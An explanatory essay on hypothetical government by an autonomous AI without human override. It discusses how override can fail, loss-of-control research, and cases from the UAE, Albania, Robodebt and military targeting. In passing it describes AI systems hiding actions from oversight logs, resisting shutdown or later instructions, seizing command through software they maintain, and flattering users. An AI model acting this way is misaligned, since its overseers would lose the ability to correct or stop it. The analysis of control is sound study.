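# Government by an autonomous AI without human override: what is at stake

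## What would it mean for an AI to govern without human override?

Government by an autonomous AI without human override is a hypothetical form of rule in which an AI system makes a state's executive decisions and directs the police and armed forces that carry them out, and no person can stop, reverse or replace those decisions. No state works this way today. The idea belongs partly to AI safety research, which studies how people might permanently lose control of AI systems, and partly to political theory, where concern about unaccountable rulers long predates computers.

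The usual definition of a state comes from the sociologist Max Weber. His 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defines it as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Burglars and private guards use force too, but a state exists when force counts as lawful only if the state uses or permits it, and most people go along with this most of the time. Weber assumed that people would be the ones claiming this monopoly.

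The executive is the part of the state that applies general rules to particular people. A parliament can pass a tax law, but someone in the executive has to decide which house to seize for unpaid tax, sign the order and send the officers. Courts also depend on the executive. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* in 1788 that judges control neither armed force nor public money and need the executive's help to enforce their judgments. So a country could keep a human parliament and human judges and still have an AI government, if the AI commanded the police and was free to ignore parliament and the courts.

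### From advice to command

If a woman owes several years of property tax in a country where the law allows the state to seize and sell her house, an AI system could have a larger or smaller part in what happens next.

1. Advice. The system ranks debtors and recommends seizure. An official reads the file and makes up her own mind.
2. Default. The system drafts the order and fills in the form. The official still has to approve it, but approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification.
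3. Veto. The system decides. The order goes out after ten days unless the official blocks it.
4. Execution. The system issues the order, transfers the title and books the eviction, and no official has authority to cancel. The officers who will change the locks still answer to a human police chief.
5. Command. The system also commands the officers, or the machines that do the job in their place.

The move from default to veto is bigger than it looks, because an overworked office will quite often do nothing. Under a veto, an official who does nothing puts the woman out of her house, whereas before the same inaction would have left her in it.

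AI government without override begins at command. Under execution, people have lost the legal authority to stop an eviction but can still physically prevent it, since the police chief can decline to send anyone and take the consequences. Under command, the chief no longer has that option. Only individual officers can refuse, and if machines carry out the evictions, nobody can. The system also has to direct the executive as a whole, including the force that people would otherwise use against it. An AI that runs only a tax office with a few eviction robots is not a government, because the rest of the state can retake the office by force. An official title doesn't show that an AI has this kind of control, as Albania's appointment of a chatbot as a minister suggests.

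### What makes a veto real

The line between veto and execution is much clearer in law than in practice. An official's veto is effective only if she learns of the decision in time, has the legal authority and physical means to stop it, and has an acceptable alternative.

These conditions fit well with the account of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which complains that writing on losing control of AI seldom explains what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Whoever is in control must be able to revise those goals and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to counter disturbances from their surroundings, which cyberneticists call requisite variety, and subordinates whose goals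 do not conflict with their own. An official with a veto is a small control loop of this kind and can fail at several points.

Human override can fail when the person who holds it lacks the necessary information. The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had the authority to fly the aircraft by hand, but ice crystals had blocked the airspeed sensors and made the speed readings unreliable. Chin and colleagues use the crash as an example of a sensing failure that ends in a complete loss of control. An official who can veto the seizure of any house on a list, but sees only a monthly total, is in a similar position because she learns of each seizure after the house has been sold.

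The authority to halt a process can belong to the wrong people. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the risk that its O-ring seals would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers, under schedule pressure, launched anyway. Chin and colleagues rightly classify this as bad decision-making, but it also shows that a procedure can allow for a halt while the people who see the reason for one are unable to order it. Less clear-cut cases may be more common. Chin and colleagues observe that users of military command systems often defer to flawed AI recommendations, especially when time is short or when nobody is sure who may intervene.

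Human override also requires the physical means to carry it out. The Formula 1 driver Ayrton Senna died after leaving the track at the 1994 San Marino Grand Prix. On the account that Chin and colleagues follow, his steering column had fractured, so he could no longer turn the car although he was in sole charge of it. Their software equivalent is a system that runs somewhere far away, or on a blockchain, where nobody can switch it off. Similarly, if the land registry's software does not accept the official's cancellation, her decision has no effect on the register.

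The last condition, an affordable alternative, is the easiest to overlook. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced an AI assistant that handled a reported 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and, by the company's count, did the work of 700 agents. Klarna sharply reduced hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna's managers had the right to switch the assistant off at any time, but that right became harder to use as they employed fewer people. They could reverse course because they could still hire, whereas a state that let its last tax assessors go twenty years ago might not be able to find more.

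Skills may disappear along with staff. Chin and colleagues report randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the experimenters then removed without warning. These people went on to solve 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had an assistant. This is weak evidence that ministries would lose skills, because it comes from individuals doing school mathematics.

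The definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* implies that override is not all that matters. Chin and colleagues argue that people might keep control of the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling AI systems. If an AI government kept the streets safe and assessed taxes fairly, the householder would achieve many of her goals, perhaps more than under her present government. But she and everyone else would have lost the ability to change what the state is trying to do. That loss matters in practice because circumstances change. A rule that seizes houses for small arrears may be tolerable in a boom but ruinous in a slump, and people who cannot revise the rule will be unable to stop it from damaging the larger purpose it was meant to serve.

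Control is always relative to somebody, as Chin and colleagues stress. On her own, the householder mostly had no override to lose, but citizens acting together through elections, appeals and courts can override decisions that none of them could override alone.

### Losing control and giving it away

"Loss of control" is the general term in AI safety for the disappearance of human override. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review by a large group of experts, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Loss of control occurs when one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

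An AI can come to govern without human override passively or actively. It happens passively when people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop checking because they trust the results. The *International AI Safety Report* connects this with automation bias, the well-documented habit of relying complacently on a machine's recommendations, and with competition, which can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. It happens actively when the system undermines control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. A tax office loses control passively if its officials approve thousands of seizure orders a week without opening the files, and actively if the system keeps some of the orders out of the log that the officials read. Householders could lose their homes in both cases,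 but the remedies would be different.

The following year's edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), replaced "no clear path" with a more demanding test: regaining control has to be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a study of how to respond to such events, treats the difference between extremely costly and impossible as the critical distinction and builds its classification on it. For a state, that difference is enormous. If regaining control is extremely costly, people might have to fight, or spend years rebuilding a civil service while little tax comes in. If they also lack the physical means to regain control, they may not be able to do so at all.

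Most of the research concerns active loss of control. The 2025 report said that passive loss of control had received particularly limited study, and the 2026 edition limits its chapter to active scenarios, leaving the rest to a footnote. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. It also excluded passive and delegated pathways. This gap matters here because an AI government could begin with legislators deliberately voting to abolish the last human veto, without any inattention on their part or any system escaping control.

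A small part of the literature discusses deliberate surrender of control to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some AI researchers think humanity ought to cede control to superior systems, and that one motivated person might bring this about by instructing a capable system to resist interference and ignore later requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both passive ceding and active undermining of control as loss of control, and adds that deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems could also cause it. The term "control inversion", which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also fits. It means that the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. One example would be a police force that takes its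 orders from the system it might one day have to switch off.

Uuk and colleagues set out four kinds of control distinguished by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Suppose a minister tells the system to collect all the tax that people owe. Under explicit control, it follows the words literally and evicts a family over a rounding error. Under implicit control, it has enough common sense to ignore rounding errors. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the minister probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts on its own estimate of what people would approve of, without waiting for the minister. A well-meaning AI government would be a case of delegated control, and Yampolskiy argues that full delegation amounts to loss of control, however benign the estimate.

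Some AI forecasters have recently begun to use the term "handoff", and they distinguish handing off decisions from handing off trust. People hand off decisions when an AI system decides autonomously, or when a human formally approves its recommendations but in practice accepts all of them. They hand off trust when they put a system in a position to do them grave harm and rely on it not being disposed to. Either can happen largely without the other. A ministry could let a system settle every tax assessment while human auditors and a human police force could still reverse them all, which would hand off many decisions but little trust. Or a government could make every decision itself but have an AI system write and maintain the software that runs its police radios, weapons and computer network. That system would rank very low on a scale from advice to command, yet it might be able to seize command.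 An AI government without human override involves both kinds of handoff on the largest scale possible within a country.

Critics of the distinction reply that trust in this sense is everywhere. If all the employees of a country's companies and ministries acted together, they could expropriate every shareholder, yet nobody says that shareholders have handed off trust to the workforce. The critics suggest it would be more useful to ask how much oversight remains and whether power sits in one AI system or in several that compete. That seems right as a point about measurement, but millions of employees would have to agree with one another before they could act together, while a single AI system in command of the police could act without any such agreement.

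### Rule by a machine, rule through a machine

If a dictator uses an AI to govern but can overrule it, the government is still a human dictatorship. The 2026 report's definition covers systems outside *anyone's* control, so if a president can call off the seizure of the house, people have not lost control of the AI in that sense, even if 50 million citizens have no say in what it does. An AI governs without human override only if nobody could reverse its orders and have the reversal obeyed. The householder may be unable to tell whether anyone could, because a ruler might blame the system for decisions he could have stopped, and a committee that formally oversees the system might not have refused it anything for years.

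An AI that a person uses to govern can also end up governing by itself. Suppose a president orders the system to obey nobody after his death, or to treat any later change to its instructions as an attack. He governs through it while he is alive, but it continues to govern after he dies.

Weber's definition also includes a territory, and an AI government over one territory differs from an AI government over the world. If an AI governed a single country, its people might be able to leave, foreign states could trade with it or refuse to, and an outside army might, as a last resort, restore a human government. Outsiders might therefore be able to remove the AI, with extreme difficulty, even if the inhabitants could not. If one such system governed the world, a version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, there would be no other country to flee to and no foreign state to intervene.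 A country's AI government might grow into a world government by conquest or treaty, but this would take further steps, and showing that a national AI government is dangerous does not establish that a global one will follow.

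## How far have governments handed decisions to AI, and does human override survive?

Governments have so far handed AI systems a good deal of routine paperwork, some of the advising of ministers and, in war, part of the search for targets. None of this amounts to government by AI, because in every case below people still have the legal authority to overrule the system and still command the police and the army. Whether they can use that authority in practice is less certain, and one of the clearest failures of human override involved no AI.

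### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious programme. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the federal government would move half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which carries out chains of tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. The state news agency WAM, in *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), quotes him as promising "autonomous execution and decision-making" and calling AI the government's "executive partner". If half the government worked that way, officials would have at most a veto over much of what it did.

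Officials have since described a more limited role for AI. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, compared an AI agent to an extra team member who does the tasks you assign, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). A government workshop in August took "human leads, AI enables" as its core principle, according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by" agentic AI across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

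The change of wording may be accidental, but it makes the target much easier to meet. A ministry whose clerks ask an AI assistant to summarise each file could call all its work AI-supported without delegating a single decision. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says half is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, particularly simple, high-volume ones. He says problems of trust, governance and accountability still hold back full autonomy in complex areas.

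The programme has five tracks: training, technology and data, internal operations, strategy and governance, and public services. Internal operations include human resources, procurement, finance, internal audit and legislative affairs, according to Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities*. The strategy track includes policymaking. Al Gergawi's targets for it are to make complex decisions ten times faster and to improve their accuracy and quality by 100%, though the second target seems hard to measure. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, both at the centre of power, have set higher targets than the rest of government. The ministry wants to convert 75% of its work to agentic AI and the court 75% of its services, as Zawya reported in *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. As Al Gergawi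 described them, none of the five tracks includes command of the police or the armed forces.

Far less than this was running by late November 2026. In May, Al Gergawi said his ministry had around 140 AI assistants. The government launched four agents on the same day, described in The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). One helps tax auditors verify data, one streamlines purchasing, one finds information for staff who deal with the public, and one manages IT services and helps technicians solve faults. All but the IT agent appear to advise human staff or prepare their work, which puts them at advice or default. The IT agent may well act by itself, but only on computers.

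The first phase of the programme consisted mostly of training staff and surveying which services and tasks to convert, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). In mid-October ministers were still discussing how to connect their ministries to FedAI, the shared platform on which the agents will run, and the phased rollout of agents had yet to begin, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026). The public will get an assistant called Mira in March 2027, starting with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). The announcements are compatible with two ways of handling a work permit. If Mira only fills in the form and an official approves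 it, the decision is at default. If the permit goes through, or lapses, unless an official steps in, the decision is at veto.

In September the UAE Cabinet approved a system of 32 specialised AI advisers, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). They analyse the policies and laws that come before ministers, estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental impact, and recommend what to do, so their role is formally advisory. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a second system, which also uses agentic AI, for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", so that work continues without interruption and decisions come quickly. This system might only draft and circulate what ministers have already decided, or it might decide small matters itself between meetings. The first is likelier, given how often officials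 repeat that people lead.

The incentives may weaken human override more than the software does. Sheikh Mohammed announced in April that the government would judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new system. Al Gergawi wants 80,000 federal employees to produce as much as 800,000 would, and has tied AI training to promotions and performance reviews. If he succeeded, each employee would be responsible for ten times as much output as today and could give each piece about a tenth of the attention. An official who insisted on reading every file would look bad at her job. One remedy is to settle in advance which decisions a machine may make alone, which need human review and which people must lead, as Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC recommended in Computer Weekly. The government may be doing something similar, since the August workshop discussed a framework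 for classifying tasks.

The Decoder, in *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents*, objects that such systems will face little oversight in a country with no democratic checks and limited press freedom. That worry is fair, but it is separate from the danger of losing human override. The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies whose rulers hold the power to override, and nothing in the programme takes it from them. If the system wrongly refuses a resident a permit, he will depend on whatever appeal the rulers provide, much as he does now.

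### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister but almost nothing to decide. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the state's online portal. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, included it in his fourth government and gave it the task of cleaning up the awarding of state contracts. A year later, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a news agency report carried by Uruguay's El País, noted that the "minister" had no staff, building or budget of its own. In remarks quoted by Spain's El País in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), Rama said that he was delegating only fast data processing, not the responsibility to govern or final decisions.

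In practice, Diella helps people apply online for public services, which leaves fewer occasions to bribe a clerk, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, a Romanian summary of New York Times reporting from January 2026. The plan then was for Diella to soon gather bids for public contracts and assess which bidder was best qualified, with a record that auditors could check. By September 2026, the head of the Public Procurement Agency was telling reporters that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. So a year after its appointment, Diella had no clear role in tenders, even as an adviser.

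Accounts differ on who is legally responsible for Diella. The Albanian newspaper Veritas, in *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026), cites the presidential decree that appointed Rama, which places Diella under the prime minister's own responsibility. According to the report in the Uruguayan El País, nobody ever named a specific person as legally responsible for its decisions. Both could be right, because Rama may answer politically for the system's existence and operation while it remains open who would be liable if a company lost a contract because of a faulty ranking. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or aided a fraud, and suggested the programmer.

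The people in charge of Diella soon came under investigation. The system belongs to AKSHI, the agency that runs Albania's digital infrastructure. In late 2025 the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. They suspect agency officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. They also believe the same group had a technology entrepreneur abducted and threatened to make his company drop its complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Authorities have ordered the seizure of assets worth over 40 million euros. No court has convicted anyone, and the suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, according to 24-ore's *OCCRP*, an Albanian account of work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. There is also no sign that anyone used Diella itself for fraud.

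The case still weakens Rama's argument that software has no friends and accepts no coffees. People choose the data a procurement system receives and the criteria it uses to score bids, and those people can have friends. If a corrupt official adjusts the scoring so that his cousin's company tends to win, each award looks impartial and is harder to question than a contract he gave the cousin directly.

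Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that had brought Diella into the government. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility without basis in the constitution or law. The court rejected their request by a majority vote on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026), and the decrees remain in force.

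The court rejected the challenge on narrow grounds. The challenged wording could affect the prime minister individually but set no general rule, so the court could not review it as legislation. The lawmakers could not bring a dispute between branches of the state because they were neither a party to one nor directly harmed by one. The court also found that Diella did not actually hold a constitutional office, whatever the decrees called it, so there was no office-holder whose eligibility the court could examine.

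The court ruled more broadly on AI, noting that it had never faced such a case. It held that the use of AI cannot change the constitutional order in which public powers are exercised and officials answer for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. An Albanian government that wanted to let a machine award contracts on the machine's own authority would have to overcome that ruling. But the ruling concerns who holds power in law, so a procurement official who signs whatever ranking Diella produces would still comply with it.

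### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that having a human as the legal decision-maker can give people little protection. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated process to recover welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

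Suppose a student claimed benefits for the first half of the year, when she earned nothing, and then worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. The system would average her A$26,000 income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits, and bill her for an overpayment that never happened.

Before the scheme, a compliance officer investigated a mismatch like this and could ask the employer for records. Under Robodebt the student had to disprove the debt herself, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, the averaged figure stood. This removed most of the labour, and the number of checks rose from roughly 20,000 a year to roughly 20,000 a week.

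When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside individual debts for the same reason. The government did not appeal those decisions, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the government kept using it against everyone else. It gave way only in November 2019, conceding that Deanna Amato's debt had no lawful basis after she took her case to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. Refunds began in 2020. A royal commission published its findings in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to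 pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

On the scale from advice to command, Robodebt was a system subject to a veto, but the scheme had moved that veto from the official to the debtor, who knew least about how the debt had been calculated. Ministers and senior officials still controlled the scheme and could have stopped it on any day in those four years, but it suited them not to. The people who had good reason to stop it could, at most, get their own debts cancelled. A court that the government did not control, and whose judgment it was prepared to obey, finally ended the scheme.

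### The Chancellor Trap

The officials behind Robodebt chose their method, whereas *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) is about officials who keep the right to choose but no longer use it much. The paper separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern, which depends on handling information. A ruler who cannot read everything depends on whoever selects the documents, writes the drafts and defines what counts as good performance. When approving a polished draft takes less effort than checking the underlying record, it is sensible to approve it, and power moves, without anyone having to seize it, to the people or systems that prepare the draft.

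Niu takes the pattern from three episodes in the history of imperial China. Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao, who was planning a revolt, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, no one would tell the emperor anything the chancellor disliked. Under the Tang, emperors who found their civil service too slow began to send urgent military orders through palace eunuchs, who came to decide which reports the emperor saw first and ended up more powerful than the chancellor. The first Ming emperor abolished the office of chancellor in 1380 in order to rule directly, but the paperwork was too much for one man, and his successors came to rely on secretaries who drafted replies for them to approve. This is perhaps the most telling case, because the dependence returned even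 after the emperor had used his override in the most drastic way possible.

Niu argues that software in a modern ministry can shape an official's decision in several ways at once. A search system selects the documents she sees, a language model drafts the decision, and a performance measure rewards her for clearing files quickly. Developers often train language models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer confident and agreeable answers, so the models learn to tell users what they want to hear.

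The Emirati Cabinet's AI advisers fit this description fairly well. They examine proposals that come before ministers, recommend a course based on approved inputs and sources, and track how departments carry out the decision. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), experts from a national AI programme insisted that the system would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. Niu would accept the claim about accountability but doubt the one about judgement. A minister with ten agenda items and a neat recommendation for each would need a reason to look for an option the system left out. Because the recommendations depend on approved sources, whoever approves those sources may have more influence over decisions than some ministers.

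The analogy is limited because Zhao Gao and the Tang eunuchs wanted power and used their position to get it, while a program that ranks documents may have no such aim. Its influence may have no consistent direction, or may favor whatever its suppliers and managers prefer. The statistical evidence is also thin. Niu compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that states with more capacity and more digital administration have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after controlling for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu interprets this as consistent with failures disappearing from view inside efficient bureaucracies. But competent governments may make fewer mistakes, or the press may not be free to report them, and a count of public incidents cannot distinguish between these explanations. Niu reasonably presents the comparison as a check on plausibility.

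### Do reviewers correct the machine?

A better test is to watch what people do when they review automated advice. In 2014 Polish job centres began to use a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, helped make public. This may be an example of the Chancellor Trap, but the low rate could also mean that the algorithm was usually right, or that clerks had no better information. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing when the algorithm was wrong.

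*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An algorithm gives each report of child neglect or abuse a risk score, and hotline workers decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to compare with the score.

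People do not seem especially prone to follow machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring, because a bad algorithm, unlike a bad human adviser, can mislead every office in the country at once.

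Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives the most pessimistic assessment. It examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. The Allegheny result suggests that this is somewhat too pessimistic, at least where trained staff handle one case at a time and have their own sources of information. It also supports Niu's account of the mechanism more than it supports his fears. Reviewers can correct a system if they can get the facts independently of it. An official who sees only the system's summary of a case can't do this, whatever powers the law gives her, and much of the current effort to save officials' time involves giving them summaries.

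### Weapons and surveillance

Governments also use AI when they use force, mostly to advise on whom or what to attack. The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data and proposes targets for people to approve. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a US Army corps using Maven could run a targeting operation with about 20 people that was comparable to one that took some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Commanders can still reject any target, but an army that kept only those 20 people would struggle to work without the software.

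In war, too, the time for human review can shrink to almost nothing. In *'Lavender'* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham reported what six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the check often amounted to confirming that the target was a man, even though the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that analysts use alongside other sources. If the officers are right, Lavender's output was the default and human approval meant very little, whereas the military's account would make it advice.

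Some weapons already fire without a person approving each shot. The Phalanx gun, which protects warships, has an automatic mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles, because people react too slowly to do it. The crew turns this mode on and can turn it off again, so they keep a veto over a narrow task, and the usual targets are missiles, not people. Whether weapons should kill people without human approval was one of the two issues in a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

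In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose models the military was already using on classified networks, wanted to keep prohibiting their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend either use and that a supplier should not set limits on the armed forces beyond those in the law. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, while its rival OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

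Neither side proposed putting an AI in command. They disagreed about who may restrain the people in command, and the Pentagon had a point in objecting to a private company doing so, because Anthropic is not elected. A supplier's refusal is also a weak restraint, because a government can find another supplier. Still, the company's two exceptions cover tasks for which governments have always needed many people. Governments have had to employ people to listen, read and report in order to watch a whole population, and have had to find people willing to shoot at a crowd.

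## Why does it matter whether an AI holds the monopoly of force or competes under outside law?

When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over weapons and surveillance, the Pentagon could buy AI from OpenAI, and Anthropic could take the government to court. People living under an AI government without human override would have neither a competing provider nor a court to turn to, and this is much of the case against such a government.

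Any AI system that makes many decisions will get some of them wrong, either by mistake or because its goals differ from those of the people it deals with. If a company runs the system, those people can sue the company, complain to a regulator that can fine it or shut it down, or take their business elsewhere. All of these remedies ultimately depend on force. A company pays damages because bailiffs, backed by the police, would otherwise seize its property. Even leaving depends on force, since a customer can move her savings to another bank only if somebody will make the first bank hand them over.

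A company's AI operates under outside law, meaning rules enforced by a body it does not control. An AI that commands the police and the army has no such body above it at home. Foreign states may be stronger, but they have their own interests and rarely go to war over how another government treats its taxpayers. The arrangements that make a company's AI tolerable would therefore not protect anyone from an AI government, even if both ran on the same software. A good record in business would also not be strong evidence that a system would govern well, because the system would have earned that record among people who could punish or replace it.

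Being subject to outside law is not quite the same as being private. A public body such as a tax office is subject to outside law if courts can overrule it and the police would obey the courts, while a drug cartel that controls a province is private but subject only to its own law.

### One frozen account, two AIs

Marta, a self-employed plumber, has the same name and date of birth as a man under financial sanctions. An AI system mistakes her for him and freezes her account on a Friday afternoon, with her rent due on Monday.

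Suppose first that the system belongs to her bank. She can ask the staff to look at her passport. If they refuse, she has other options that don't require the bank's consent. She can go to an ombudsman or a court, and the court can order the bank to release the money and compensate her. A regulator can fine the bank or withdraw its licence. Meanwhile, she can open an account elsewhere and ask her customers to pay her there. This may take weeks, and it gets harder if every bank buys the same screening software, because the second bank will then turn her away too.

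Now suppose the system is the treasury of an AI government. Its order covers every bank in the country, so changing banks won't help. She can appeal, but only to the system that froze the account or to another part of the same government. A human judge might rule for her, but as Hamilton pointed out, judges need the executive to enforce their rulings. Here the executive is the party she is suing.

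| Marta's remedy | The bank's AI | The AI government's treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Staff can release the money | The system reviews its own decision |
| Another provider | Any other bank | None in the country |
| Court order | Police will enforce it | The system decides whether to enforce it |
| Regulator | Can fine or close the bank | Has no force except what the system lends it |
| New legislation | Binds the bank | Takes effect if the system applies it |
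| Emigration | Unnecessary | Possible if the system lets her cross the border |

The treasury's AI need not be malicious, and it might notice the mistake on Tuesday, release the money and apologise. But that would be its choice, whereas the bank is legally required to put the mistake right. A treasury run by people falls in between. Its orders also reach every bank, but Marta can win in court, and officials will normally comply with the ruling. Robodebt ended that way, though only after four years.

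When customers can't leave, a provider also loses a source of information. A bank that freezes accounts carelessly will lose customers, and its managers will learn that something is wrong even if no customer can say exactly what. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue more generally, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), that much of the knowledge an economy needs is tacit, and that people reveal it only by choosing among real products at real prices. They doubt that even a very capable AI planner could get this knowledge in another way. A treasury that nobody can leave would have to rely on complaints, and people tend to complain less when they fear the office that handles their complaints.

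### The deterrence condition

Economists have a simple way of describing how punishment changes behaviour, which goes back to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. A self-interested actor obeys a rule if

gain from breaking it < chance of punishment × penalty.

Suppose the bank saves €40 in staff time whenever it freezes an account without checking a passport. If one wrongful freeze in twenty leads to a €2,000 penalty, the expected penalty is €100, so the bank does better to check. If a lazy regulator catches only one in a hundred, the expected penalty falls to €20 and the bank will skip the check. Outside law often fails this way, but people can fix it by hiring more inspectors or raising the fine.

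An AI government would control both numbers on the right-hand side. It would set the chance of punishment by running the inspectors, and the size of the penalty by applying it. If it sets either number to zero, the product is zero and any gain makes breaking the rule worthwhile. Even if it kept the fine, the treasury would be paying itself, so the fine would cost the government nothing.

A punisher can also profit from punishing. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition around 1600, which was largely autonomous. The king and the nobility could do little to restrain it. It took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. It particularly targeted merchants of Jewish descent, many of whom were rich. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they could not recover a loan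 once the Inquisition had imprisoned the debtor. The Inquisition damaged the whole country's trade, but none of the people harmed could stop it.

The condition applies only to actors that weigh gains against penalties. Many people keep promises when nobody is watching, and developers might train an AI to obey the law for its own sake. Deterrence would then be unnecessary, though Marta would still want a court that could correct an honest mistake. But anyone who accepts an AI government has to rely on the system's character alone, because no penalty will deter it if its character turns out worse than expected.

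### Can a sovereign bind itself?

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that no law could bind a sovereign, and that would include a sovereign AI. He thought that without effective government people would live in a state of war and constant fear of violent death, so they exchange obedience for protection. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022), which applies his theory to computer security, adds that a sovereign benefits when its subjects keep feeling threatened, because people who see no danger have less reason to obey.

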